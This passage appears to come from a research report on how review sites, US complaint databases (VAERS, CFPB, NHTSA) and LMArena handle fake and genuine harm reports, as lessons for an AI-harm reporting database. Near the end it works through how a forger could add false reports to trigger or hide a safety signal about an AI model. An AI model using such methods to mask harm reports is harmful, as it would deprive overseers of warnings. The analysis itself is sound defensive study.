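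The authors think companies may be using AI to attack their rivals. They also point out that their data contain only reviews that survived Trustpilot's filters, which may be better at removing self-praise than smears. That would fit Tripadvisor's small count of vandalism. Another, more innocent possibility is that unhappy customers use a new model to write complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with.

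Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews as AI-written in 2024, less than 1% of submissions, but Foley told NBC DFW that most AI-written reviews are not fake. Ordinary travellers use AI to polish their writing, and the company bans the results because it doesn't want "a sea of sameness". A hotel site loses little from such a ban, but a site for harm reports would lose reports from people who need help to write in English, or who ask a chatbot to put a confusing episode in order.

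### How often a flag is right

If a site receives 1,000,000 reviews and 8% are fake, a filter that catches 90% of the fakes flags 72,000 of them and misses 8,000. How far its flags can be trusted depends on how many of the 920,000 genuine reviews it also flags by mistake.

| | Flags 2% of genuine reviews | Flags 10% of genuine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews flagged | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Genuine reviews flagged | 18,400 | 92,000 |
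| All flags | 90,400 | 164,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 44% |

In general, the share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of fakes among all submissions, r the share of fakes that the filter catches, and f the share of genuine reviews that it flags by mistake. Genuine reviews are so much more numerous that a small error rate among them produces a great many false alarms.

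The right-hand column shows roughly how Ott and colleagues' program would perform on such a site if it misclassified 10% of fake reviews and 10% of genuine ones. Its flags were more reliable in the experiment because half of the reviews there were fake. On a site where only 1% of submissions were fake, even the filter in the left-hand column would be right about just 31% of the submissions it flagged.

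An overall error rate can also hide a much higher one for a small group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 920,000 genuine reviews describe serious harm, and that the filter wrongly flags 300 of them. Those 300 errors would remove 30% of the harm reports but add only about 0.03 percentage points to the error rate for genuine reviews, so the company would probably not notice.

Harm reports may well fare worse than average, because they can share many features with fakes. Someone injured by a product may never have written a review before, which both Which? and Ott and colleagues treated as a warning sign. A person who fears the company may hide their IP address. When a developer changes a model overnight, thousands of users can hit the same failure at once and describe it in similar words. The complaints about GPT-4o's flattery came in such a burst, and software that detects spikes could flag it as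 an organised attack.

Other genuine reports come late. Tripadvisor objected to Italy's proposed 15-day limit on reviews partly because reviews about serious health and safety problems tend to come in well after the deadline.

The experiments on fakes used ordinary praise and complaints, so they don't show how often filters reject real harm reports. A cautious site could send every harm report to a moderator instead of letting software reject it. But a moderator who has only the text would be in the same position as Ott's students or Meng's volunteers, and would need outside evidence, such as account records or the developer's logs, to do better than guess.

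### What "verified" meant on Trustpilot

Trustpilot's "verified" label is supposed to provide some of that evidence. About 60% of the reviews in Lerman and colleagues' data carried it. In March 2026 Italy's competition regulator fined Trustpilot €4 million, partly because the checks behind the label were inadequate.

In *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026), the Italian Competition Authority found that Trustpilot had not properly checked whether reviews were authentic, including those it labelled as verified. Trustpilot promoted its invitation tools as a protection against false reviews, but the tools let businesses choose which customers to invite. The site also made it hard for consumers to learn how it worked and how businesses used its paid services. When the case opened, ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, explained that reviews collected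 through the invitation tools were automatically labelled as verified, even without objective evidence of a purchase.

The label could fail if a business invited someone who had bought nothing, or if it invited only its happy customers, as Meriton did on Tripadvisor.

Trustpilot said it would appeal. It forbids businesses from inviting only hand-picked customers to leave reviews. In 2025 it took action against 454 paying businesses and ended the subscriptions of 121 of them for hand-picking customers or using fake reviews. It also argued that businesses can't buy a better score. Paying businesses in Italy average 4.39, compared with 4.40 for businesses that use the site actively without paying, and worldwide the company removed 15% of one-star reviews from paying and free profiles alike.

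These figures are reasonable evidence against the suspicion that Trustpilot favours businesses that pay it. They don't show whether hand-picked invitations raise scores, because the non-paying businesses in the comparison collect reviews too. Before each of OpenAI's announcements, unverified reviews on Trustpilot were about one star lower than verified ones. Lerman and colleagues suggest that this may be because businesses selectively encourage satisfied customers to post reviews, or because unhappy customers want to stay anonymous.

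### Sharing information about forgers

The broker that Which? hired sold fake reviews for Facebook, Google and Trustpilot, so what one site learns about a forger can help the others. Tripadvisor brought review sites together for a conference on fake reviews in 2022, and the Coalition for Trusted Reviews followed in 2023. Its founders include Tripadvisor, Amazon, Booking.com, Expedia Group, Glassdoor and Trustpilot.

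According to Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together*, members share information about new fraud techniques and networks of forgers, and coordinate enforcement. They have also agreed on standards for hosting reviews, such as open policies and clear ways to report a fake. Amazon does not describe members pooling the reviews themselves, as a common site for AI failures would have to do with its reports. Organisations that collect reports about AI could still copy the narrower arrangement and warn one another about people who submit false ones.

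Cooperation among the sites may not be enough. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, writes that brokers have kept up as detection has improved, and asks whether some platforms have a financial interest in letting fakes persist. Canada's Competition Bureau is looking into whether Amazon has such an interest, and has made no finding against the company.

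Governments have acted against both forgers and sites. In Singapore, 45 businesses admitted buying fakes from the Telegram operation. The regulator required them to find and remove the fakes, and to display a public apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The United States has a rule against fake reviews. In the UK, since April 2025, businesses that publish consumer reviews have had a duty to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, as well as reviews that conceal a reward.

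The EU rule is narrower. It applies to companies that present their reviews as coming from real customers, and requires them to take reasonable and proportionate steps to make sure the reviews do. It does not impose a general duty to investigate. The European Commission adds in its guidance that the checks should not make posting so difficult that genuine customers give up.

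## Assaults and unsafe homes: how travel reviews have handled harm

Tripadvisor has also removed travellers' warnings about rape and injury for reasons unrelated to whether they were true. These warnings are the travel-site posts most similar to reports of harm by AI systems, because they are rare and an outsider can seldom check them.

### The "family-friendly" rule

Kristie Love said that a security guard raped her in 2010 at the Iberostar Paraiso Maya, a resort in Mexico, and that the hotel's staff refused to call the police. She tried to warn other travellers on Tripadvisor, but the site took her post down every time because it wasn't "family friendly", according to *TripAdvisor Apologizes for Deleting Rape Victim’s Warnings About Mexican Resort* (Meyer, 2017).

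The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel published her story at the start of November 2017. McCarthy writes in *TripAdvisor Accused of Deleting Negative Accounts of Mexican Resorts* that the newspaper had found more than a dozen deleted posts, including accounts of tainted alcohol and of assaults by resort staff. Other women made similar allegations to the newspaper about the same resort.

The paper also described a forum thread in which a woman asked about the risk of blackouts, robbery and rape on Mexico's Riviera Maya. According to WGBH (2017), she got 55 replies, and Tripadvisor had removed 27 of them. Of the 28 that remained, 24 told her she would be fine and four were irrelevant. Some of the missing replies may have deserved removal, but she couldn't know that.

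Tripadvisor apologised to Love on 2 November and restored her post, which it said it had removed under an old policy, TheJournal.ie reported. It also said that anyone who suspected a crime should contact the local authorities rather than use a review site as "their primary way to share their experience". This is sensible advice, because the police can question witnesses and a review site can't. But it was little help to a guest whose hotel wouldn't call the police, and a police report doesn't warn future guests.

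Later that month the acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, wrote to a senator about the affair. In a follow-up article, Meyer (2017) reported that the agency might be looking into it.

### Three hotels with a badge

On 8 November Tripadvisor put warning badges on the pages of three Mexican hotels (Hannam, 2017, *TripAdvisor Has Added a Badge to the Hotel Pages*). A committee of employees decided which hotels got one. A badge would stay up for at most three months unless the problems persisted. Tripadvisor had long used red badges to punish hotels for fake reviews, but it called the new ones "informative, not punitive". It would not remove a hotel from the site, no matter how many complaints it received.

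The badge's text was vague. As quoted in Scroll.in's *Travel website TripAdvisor to flag hotels where cases of sexual assault*, it said Tripadvisor "has been made aware of recent media reports or events" and suggested that readers do more research. The same wording covered health problems, discrimination and sexual assault, so guests couldn't tell which of these had been reported.

Accounts differ on what would trigger a badge. A company spokesman told the Las Vegas Sun that the warnings drew on news reports and comments from Tripadvisor's users, while The Caterer mentions only "credible media sources". Relying on the press helps because a reporter has usually spoken to the people involved. But most assaults never reach a newspaper, and it took seven years for one to cover Love's post.

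Under the three-month limit, the first badges were due to come down in February 2018 unless the committee extended them. In March 2019 Fortune (2019) described new problems the Guardian had uncovered. A woman had told Tripadvisor that a tour guide whose services it listed had raped her, and the company told her to post a first-person review about it. Tripadvisor, which in 2010 had treated a report of rape as unfit for its pages, was now treating one as an ordinary review. Such a review would inform other travellers but wouldn't oblige anyone to investigate.

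### Safety reviews on Airbnb

Journalists uncovered the Tripadvisor cases one by one, so the cases don't show how common such reports are or whether readers act on them. *Safety Reviews on Airbnb* (Culotta, Jin and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) measured both on the home-rental site Airbnb.

They searched for keywords in 4.8 million guest reviews from Atlanta, Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York, written between July 2015 and December 2019. To choose the keywords, they started with "unsafe", "dangerous", "scary" and their synonyms, had assistants label about 4,500 matching reviews, and kept the words that usually indicated a real complaint. This left 41 words for danger in the neighbourhood and 50 for danger inside the home. A neighbourhood word counted only if it appeared within 20 words of a term such as "area" or "outside". In a later check of several thousand matches, a little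 over three-quarters were correct, and the errors included a review by a guest who had watched a scary movie on Netflix.

The paper defines safety broadly. The most common keywords for unsafe homes were "worst", "mold", "stained" and "filthy", and the second most common for unsafe neighbourhoods was "homeless". Many of these guests were complaining about dirt, or felt uneasy near poor people, so the results are only a rough guide to how readers would respond to a report of assault. The neighbourhood reviews were somewhat related to crime. Ranking the zip codes in each city by the number of such reviews so far and by reported crime gave two rankings with a correlation of 0.58, but the correlation between the raw monthly figures was only 0.04.

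Even with this broad definition, just 0.51% of reviews mentioned a safety problem, or about one in 195. Only 8.5% of listings received a safety review, and most of those received just one.

The authors measured how these reviews affected a host's business by comparing each listing before and after its first one, allowing for whatever else was happening in the same zip code that month. After a review about the neighbourhood, occupancy fell by 1.45% and the average price per night by 1.47%. After a review about the home itself, they fell by 2.41% and 1.46%. The effect on occupancy was about twice as large for listings with 13 or fewer reviews, where a warning is easier to find.

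The guests who wrote the warnings reacted much more strongly. After complaining about a neighbourhood, they booked 60% less on Airbnb than similar guests who had made no such complaint, and after complaining about the home, 48% less. The data included a booking only if it was in one of the five cities and the guest reviewed it, so some of these people may have stopped writing reviews rather than stopped booking. Still, the measured drop in their bookings was far larger than the one or two percent of occupancy that hosts lost once other people could read the complaints.

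Some of these guests had booked a listing that already had a warning about the neighbourhood. Their later bookings still fell by 52%, so the warning had done little to prepare them.

### What Airbnb would gain by hiding warnings

In December 2019 Airbnb announced that it might remove reviews about "circumstances entirely outside of another's control", which could include a dangerous street. Some guests complained that Airbnb had deleted or blocked their reviews, but Culotta and his co-authors found no sign of systematic removal up to the end of 2020.

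They then asked what the company would gain from such a policy. They modelled how guests choose between Airbnb, hotels and the rival rental site VRBO, and used the model to simulate several ways of treating reviews about unsafe neighbourhoods. In the table, the benefit to guests is consumer surplus, the value they get from a stay beyond what they pay for it. The figures assume hosts don't change their prices.

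| Policy | Benefit to guests | Value of Airbnb bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the reviews without guests noticing | −1.2% | +0.3% |
| Hide them, with guests aware of the average risk | −1.0% | −0.05% |
| Make every guest as wary as those who wrote one | +9.8% | −2.7% |
| Remove every listing that has one | −5.0% | −2.9% |

Hiding the reviews earns Airbnb only slightly more, and only if guests don't notice. Warning everyone has a far larger effect, reducing bookings by up to 6% if guests also become wary of nearby listings. Liad Wagman, who co-wrote the paper, says in INFORMS's *Airbnb Safety Reviews Can Turn Off Some* (2025) that a lack of transparency can raise revenue in the short term but undermine consumers' trust.

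The third row's large benefit to guests is the least reliable figure. It comes from making the average guest's dislike of neighbourhood warnings more than 35 times stronger, to match the behaviour of guests who had felt unsafe themselves. In effect, the model treats every stay at a listing with a warning as equally bad. But by the paper's rough estimate, only about 3% of stays at those listings led to a complaint about the neighbourhood. Most guests there were probably fine, and would gain much less from being steered away.

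The last row shows why removing every listing with a single warning would also be a mistake. It would hurt guests as well as Airbnb, because guests would lose many homes they would have enjoyed.

### Three assaults in 500 reviews

Suppose a hotel has 500 reviews that average 4.5, and three more guests report assaults and give it one star. Its new average is

(500 × 4.5 + 3 × 1) / 503 = 4.48.

Seven guests who gave three stars because breakfast was slow would have the same effect. If the site rounds averages to one decimal place, the hotel's page still shows 4.5, and it would take eight reports of assault to lower it to 4.4.

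Airbnb's own ratings were almost as uninformative. Listings with a neighbourhood warning averaged 9.09 out of 10, compared with 9.18 for the others. The listings with warnings also had higher occupancy, perhaps because busy homes have more guests who might report something. A traveller who took popularity as a sign of safety would have been drawn towards them.

Adding safety to the average helps very little. In the 2023 version of their study, Culotta and colleagues simulated a rating in which a score for neighbourhood safety counted for one-seventh of the total. Guests gained 0.01%, compared with 0.175% in the same model if everyone was fully alert to the warnings. (The 2025 version has much larger effects because the authors changed the model.)

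A separate count of serious reports would be more useful. If one review in 10,000 contained a false accusation of assault, then among 10,000 hotels with 500 reviews each, about 490 would have at least one false accusation, but probably none would have three. Three reports about the same hotel would therefore be much stronger evidence than one if the reporters were independent, but a rival could easily post all three from different accounts.

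The count therefore means little until someone investigates. An investigator could establish that the three reporters are different people, ask each what happened, and find out whether they describe the same employee. Reporters also need a private way to reach the investigator. The woman who wrote to Tripadvisor about the tour guide might have been willing to share a police report or the names of witnesses, but not to publish them in a review. Official complaint databases already collect reports of harm without turning them into a star rating.

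### When the accusation is false

Taking single reports seriously makes forgery easier. A rival needs many fake reviews to lower the average rating of a hotel with a long record, but only one fake report to trigger a warning if the site posts one after a single report of assault.

That one fake could ruin a small guesthouse. The losses in the Airbnb study were modest, but most of those reviews concerned things like mould or an uncomfortable street, and an accusation of rape could do far more damage. Warnings about nearby streets can also hurt hosts who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation where every guest became wary, listings in low-income zip codes lost 5.9% of their bookings by value, compared with 0.7% in high-income ones.

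Review sites usually deal with complaints by letting the business reply. Research by Proserpio and Zervas, which Culotta and his co-authors summarise, found that hotels that responded to reviews gained 0.12 stars and received 12% more reviews. They also got fewer but longer negative reviews, apparently because unhappy guests were less likely to post a short complaint that they couldn't defend. This is mostly an improvement for complaints about service. But a guest who has been assaulted may stay silent if she expects the hotel to dispute her story in public. If she does write and the hotel denies it, readers can't tell which account is true.

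A court can hear witnesses, so defamation law offers the business a stronger remedy. In England, a business has to show that the accusation caused it serious financial loss or is likely to, and a reviewer who says the accusation is true has to prove it. In the United States, the business generally has to prove that the accusation is false. Section 230, a federal law, protects American sites from most claims over what their users post, so the business usually has to sue the reviewer. If the reviewer is anonymous, the business first has to find out who they are.

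A guesthouse may not have the time or money for all of this. The law can also silence honest people, because a guest who was alone with her attacker may be unable to prove what he did.

Tripadvisor used its badge to tell readers that there were reports about a hotel without endorsing them. A better notice would include the kind of harm, the hotel's reply and whether anyone had investigated. It would still carry some legal risk, because English law treats repeating an accusation much like making it.

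## Government complaint databases: vaccines, banks and cars

American government agencies collect millions of reports of harm from the public every year. Their databases on vaccines, financial products and cars all accept unproven reports, but the agencies handle those reports differently.

| | Vaccines (VAERS) | Financial products (CFPB) | Cars (NHTSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone | Consumers and people acting for them | Car owners; anyone may also petition for an investigation |
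| What gets checked | Whether a health problem turns up unusually often | Whether the complainant is a customer | Whether a defect caused the crashes, if the agency looks into them |
| Who checks it | Government scientists | The company that the complaint is about | Government engineers, using the manufacturer's data |
| What the public sees | The reports, without patients' names | Basic data on complaints and, until August 2026, many complainants' own words | The complaints, and the reasons for rejecting a petition |

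### VAERS: collect first, check later

Two federal health agencies, the CDC and the FDA, run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. It accepts reports from anyone, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. CDC's *Advisory Guide to the Interpretation of VAERS Data* encourages doctors to report every health problem that follows a vaccination, even if they don't think the vaccine caused it.

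A doctor who sees one patient with an inflamed heart can't tell whether a vaccine caused it. If doctors reported only the side effects they found plausible, VAERS would miss the ones nobody expected.

The reports become useful when scientists compare how many they receive with how many they would expect by coincidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 in every million young men develop myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in an ordinary year. If a million young men get a vaccine, about one of them will develop myocarditis in the following week by chance. If scientists receive 40 reports for that week, coincidence can't explain them, and a few mistaken or fake reports wouldn't change that conclusion.

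Myocarditis turned up unusually often in VAERS reports after vaccination against COVID-19, especially in teenage boys and young men. Dai and colleagues, who propose a similar system for AI called aggregated individual reporting, use it as their example of a pattern that should lead to action. The CDC calls such a pattern a signal. Scientists may follow it up in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on medical records, or through a network of clinical specialists. For myocarditis, later studies confirmed a small but real risk. Researchers knew to look for it because of the VAERS reports, but they needed other data to establish the cause.

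Almost any vaccine can look deadly if deaths after vaccination aren't compared with the number expected by coincidence. Among ten million people with an annual death rate of 1%, about 1,900 die in any given week, vaccinated or not. Infants get vaccines at the age when sudden infant death syndrome is most common, so some will die soon after a vaccination by chance. Opponents of vaccination still often present the number of deaths in VAERS as proof that vaccines are dangerous, The Washington Informer reports. The count can also miss real harm, because many people never report a health problem. It is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the harm a vaccine has done.

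Until May 2025, the public VAERS files contained only the first report about a given patient, vaccine and dose. They now also include later reports about the same case, HHS's *Guide to Interpreting VAERS Data* explains. This gives researchers a fuller picture, but it makes careless counts even less reliable, because anyone who counts reports instead of patients will count some cases twice.

VAERS also has little protection against deliberate falsehoods. HHS, the department to which both agencies belong, describes a false report that would still be in the database if its author hadn't removed it himself. HHS defends VAERS by saying that it only identifies possible problems, which other systems and experts then evaluate. That is a good answer to an occasional prank, which is lost among thousands of honest reports, but an organised campaign could create a false signal or hide a real one.

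People would misuse raw counts from a public database of AI harm in the same way. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some of them will fall ill or die within a day of using it, whatever it told them. Health agencies can estimate how many such coincidences to expect because they know roughly how many vaccine doses people have received. A chatbot's developer usually has the equivalent usage figures.

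### The CFPB: ask the company

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates American lenders and other financial companies, sends most of the complaints it receives to the companies involved. A company checks whether the complainant is a customer and has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs more time. In 2025 companies answered 99.6% of complaints on time, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Almost a third of credit-card complaints ended with money or some other remedy for the customer.

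However, the CFPB doesn't decide whose account of a dispute is true. It also doesn't verify the payments companies say they made to complainants, which came to about $105 million in 2025.

The system is also overloaded. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Complaints about credit reports and similar consumer records made up 88% of the 2025 total. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three big American credit bureaus, keep files on how people have borrowed and repaid, and a bad entry can make a loan more expensive or keep someone from renting an apartment. Some "credit repair" businesses therefore offer to get bad entries removed, including accurate ones.

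In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the surge on these businesses, on social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, and on AI tools that can act on a person's behalf. The three bureaus reported that 2.1 million complaints in 2025 had ended with a remedy other than money, such as a correction or deletion, up from 1.3 million the year before. Some of the people who complained must have had real errors in their files. But the chance of a deletion also gives people a reason to dispute accurate entries, while those who file false reports to VAERS gain no similar benefit.

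Many of the complaints were copies. In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, McKenna (2026) compared the 3.8 million complaint texts that the bureau had published since 2015. McKenna, who runs a website about fraud and used an AI model to prepare the analysis, found that three in five of the texts from 2025 matched another word for word. A quarter of all the texts came from 204 letters, each used about 4,700 times on average.

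A copied letter can still describe a real error, since many honest people use templates for official complaints. Identical letters also don't show that AI wrote them. A forger using a language model would more likely word each letter differently, and McKenna's search for exact matches would miss those letters. The CFPB says language models and AI agents help people flood the system, but its annual report gives no count of AI-written complaints.

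Checking that complainants were customers did little to stop the flood of complaints. Companies confirmed the relationship and gave a substantive answer in 5.4 million cases in 2025. Almost every American adult has a file at the credit bureaus, so a credit repair firm can find as many real customers as it needs. Expedia's check was stronger because a forger had to book a room. If an AI system offers free accounts, requiring proof of use would be nearly as weak a check as requiring proof of a credit file.

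Companies can also return a complaint because they suspect fraud, and the CFPB then leaves it out of the public database. Like hotels that mark guests as no-shows, these companies have an interest in which complaints count. They returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud in 2025, and one of the three credit bureaus was responsible for more than 90% of those returns. The three bureaus are very similar businesses, so the difference probably has more to do with how each used the option than with how many fraudsters it faced. The CFPB has since said that companies were applying such categories inconsistently and has promised more specific instructions.

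### New hurdles, and then no more stories

The CFPB made it harder to file a complaint in 2026. Early in the year it added several pages of warnings, made people attest that their complaints were true and asked for personal details to confirm their identities, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. It also told people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before coming to the government. By June it required anyone opening an online account to verify an email address and a mobile number, and it planned to check postal addresses too.

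These measures help to show that each complainant is a real and distinct person, but they would not stop a thousand real people from pasting in the same letter. The rule about going to the credit bureau first may do more, though it is hard to enforce. In 88% of complaints about credit reports, people said they had already tried to settle the matter with the company, but the companies' own figures differ.

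Consumer advocates think the hurdles will also keep out people with genuine problems. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* calls the warnings aggressive and points out that errors in a credit file can raise a person's costs throughout their financial life. Three pages of warnings are likely to deter someone trying to fix one wrong entry more than they deter a firm that files complaints for a living.

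On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing its charts of the complaint data and complainants' own accounts, which it calls narratives. It said that narratives were one-sided and unrepresentative, that it had no practical way to verify them, and that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It moved the old narratives to an online reading room for public records. It still collects new complaints and sends them to companies.

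The public lost the narratives, the most informative part of the database. A category such as "Incorrect information on your report" doesn't show what was incorrect or what happened when the customer complained. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) writes that he repeatedly used the narratives in his reporting for ProPublica because people's frustration, in their own words, often pointed to larger trends. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, deputy director Diane Thompson accused the bureau of hiding corporate wrongdoing.

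The CFPB's description of the narratives is fair, but it was just as true during the more than ten years the bureau published them. VAERS also publishes unverified reports, with a guide to their limitations. By McKenna's count, 204 letters make up a quarter of the texts, so the bureau could take the less drastic step of grouping matching letters, publishing each one once with the number of people who sent it, and keeping the other accounts public. AI letters with different wording would still get through, but readers could find the original accounts among the copies.

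### Teslas that seemed to accelerate by themselves

The car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can go further than the other two agencies because cars record what their drivers do.

In December 2019 Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall Teslas for sudden unintended acceleration. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) describes him as a well-known Tesla short-seller, someone who would profit if the company's shares fell. That was a reason to examine his argument closely, but the complaints he cited came from other people. He eventually identified 232 complaints, 203 of which described crashes. Fortune (2020) reported that he argued the number of complaints pointed to a serious malfunction, and that Tesla's complaint rate was much higher than other vehicles'.

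NHTSA opened its review on 13 January 2020. By 21 February, Sparks had found 70 complaints filed since that date. His letter of the previous September had cited only 110 incidents in all. Teslas are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in under six weeks. News of the review may have prompted owners to report older crashes, or made them more likely to blame the car for new ones. Either could sharply increase complaints without anyone lying or any change in the product.

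NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) covers 217 crashes, including 14 that Sparks had not cited. The agency had data from the cars or their cameras for 118 of them. It found no case in which a car accelerated without a press on the accelerator. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with data, the driver pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90% the driver never braked, and in the other 10% the driver began braking less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that the drivers had meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal.

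One driver said she had stopped in her driveway and was waiting for the garage door to open when her Model 3 leapt forward into a stone wall. Video from the car showed that the car never stopped moving and the garage doors stayed closed. According to the log, the accelerator went from 0 to 88% in about a second, and the driver braked just before the crash. She owned the car, used it and crashed it, so her complaint would have passed the first three checks. Her account conflicted with the log only on the cause, and nothing suggests that she was lying.

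Sparks thought another complaint was especially strong because the driver was outside the car. The owner parked a Model S on a sloping driveway, got out and watched it move towards the street. The log showed that the car was switched off and its motors were producing no force. Fresh snow covered the driveway, and NHTSA concluded that the car had most likely slid.

NHTSA blamed the drivers in all the sudden-acceleration cases that Sparks had cited, although it had no vehicle data for 99 of the 217 crashes. Driver error is a reasonable inference for those 99, because the crashes happened in similar places and repair records for 204 of the cars showed no pattern of faulty parts, but it is weaker than the finding for crashes with data.

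Most of the data also came from Tesla, the company under suspicion. Sparks wrote that many owners had complained of Tesla's refusal to share data after a crash. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla blames drivers who wreck its cars*, in 2018 Tesla apparently required a subpoena before giving drivers their own logs, citing privacy. Owners could read the separate crash recorder themselves, but that cost $995. One driver said it wasn't worth the time or money to subpoena such a large company.

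Outsiders without the logs had to guess. Ronald Belt wrote two papers blaming faults in the cars. He based the first on a graph he drew from a driver's account of a phone call in which a Tesla engineer had described a log. According to NHTSA, the log could not have recorded the pattern in the graph. Belt's second paper used data from the Model 3's crash recorder, but Tesla's software had reversed the sign of the acceleration, so the car appeared to slow down when it was speeding up. Tesla later corrected the error.

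Belt also argued that an electrical fault could make the car register a pressed pedal when no one was touching it. If so, the log would be wrong in the cases that mattered. NHTSA replied that the pedal has two independent sensors and that a separate processor cuts the power if their signals don't make sense. Owners can't easily test that answer without access to Tesla's designs. If AI developers' logs became the main evidence about harm, outsiders would have the same difficulty checking them.

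### Did the design mislead the drivers?

The logs could show that drivers pressed the accelerator, but not why. In March 2023 Costas Lakafossis, a Greek accident investigator, petitioned NHTSA to recall every Tesla built since 2013, arguing that the controls encouraged drivers to press the wrong pedal. A Tesla slows down strongly when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so people can drive for long periods and hardly touch the brake. In an emergency they may press the accelerator because their foot is already on it. Lakafossis wanted Tesla to make drivers take their foot off the pedals occasionally, and press the brake before coming to a complete stop.

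NHTSA rejected the petition in March 2026, almost three years after opening it. The review covered about 2.26 million cars, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). The agency found only a handful of collisions that might fit the theory, and in those the cars had responded correctly to their drivers. It also said most makers of electric cars use similar controls, and that it knew of no evidence that Lakafossis's proposal would have prevented the crashes.

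Lakafossis had not claimed that the cars disobeyed their drivers, so it is irrelevant that they obeyed. The small number of relevant collisions is a better argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the dozens of pedal errors NHTSA had identified in 2021. About half of those earlier crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. Tesla's controls may confuse new owners, or people may press the wrong pedal in any unfamiliar car. Comparing new Tesla owners with new owners of other cars could help separate the two explanations. NHTSA's remark that other manufacturers use the same design doesn't separate them, because a common design can still cause mistakes.

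### How many false reports does it take?

Sparks compared Tesla's complaint rate with other cars' rates, which requires knowing how many cars are on the road. When nobody knows how many people use a product, statisticians can compare the reports with one another instead. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (a / A) / (b / B),

where a of the A reports about one product name a particular harm, and b of the B reports about all other products name it. A ratio of 1 means that the harm makes up the same share of reports for that product as for the others. The usual alarm goes off at 2, provided that at least three reports name the harm and the difference is too large to be a likely accident.

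Suppose a database of AI harm has 1,000 reports about model M, of which 10 mention harm H, and 9,000 reports about other models, of which 90 mention H. The share is 1% in both groups, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. The table shows how a forger could change these numbers, both in this case and if M really had a problem and 40 of its 1,000 reports mentioned H.

| Situation | Reports of H about M | Reports of H about others | Ratio |
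|---|---|---|---|
| M is no worse than the others | 10 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 1 |
| A forger adds 11 false reports of H about M | 21 of 1,011 | 90 of 9,000 | 2.08 |
| M really is worse | 40 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 4 |
| A forger adds 1,001 irrelevant reports about M | 40 of 2,001 | 90 of 9,000 | just under 2 |
| A forger adds 92 false reports of H about others | 40 of 1,000 | 182 of 9,092 | just under 2 |

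Eleven false reports are therefore enough to cast suspicion on an ordinary model. A forger who wants to hide a real problem among irrelevant complaints needs more than 1,000 of them, but only 92 false reports are needed if they accuse the other models of the same harm. H is so rare that 92 reports double its share of the other models' reports. If there are nine other models with 1,000 reports each, each would receive ten or eleven false reports, too few to set off an alarm for any of them.

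As with fake hotel ratings, a forger needs more false reports when there are more genuine ones. Raising the share from 1% to 2% takes 11 false reports if the database already holds 1,000 reports, but 1,021 if it holds 100,000. This is a good argument for pooling reports in one large database instead of splitting them among ten small ones.

Genuine reports can also distort the ratio. If M's developer raised its prices and 1,001 customers complained, the signal for H would drop below 2, as it does in the table. Credit complaints could mask other problems in the CFPB's database in the same way. Publicity raises the ratio when it prompts a burst of reports about one harm, as it may have done with Tesla. If every model has the same flaw, the ratio stays at 1 however much damage the flaw does. Flaws often carry over from one AI system to another, so a pooled database would also need planned tests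 that measure how often each system fails.

False alarms are easier to correct than missed ones. If eleven false reports set off an alarm, an investigator can read all eleven, ask for transcripts and discover that the reports are false. But if false reports about other models keep M's ratio below 2, no alarm goes off, and the investigator has no particular reason to read M's 40 genuine reports. A database that receives reports of serious harm should therefore have people read a sample of them even when the ratios look normal.

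## LMArena: a public ranking of AI models built from users' votes

LMArena, now called Arena, is the nearest thing AI has to Tripadvisor. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to the website compare chatbots' answers without knowing which models wrote them, and their votes produce a public ranking of the models. A high ranking is good publicity for a developer, so developers have much the same reason to cheat as hotels do.

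### From two answers to a score

A visitor types a question, and the site sends it to two models picked largely at random. The visitor reads both answers, votes for the better one or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Visitors can also leave without voting.

If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Every competitor gets a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely one is to beat the other:

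P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)),

where a and b are the scores of A and B. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes between them.

Software calculates the scores that best fit all the votes so far. The scores are relative, so a model can move up the ranking just because a rival has lost votes to a third model.

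Each voter has just received both answers on the site, so Arena has better proof of use than a hotel-booking site. It also has the conversation, so it can confirm what each model wrote. But asking a question is free, unlike booking a room, and Arena can't tell whether a vote is sincere.

### Recognising an anonymous model

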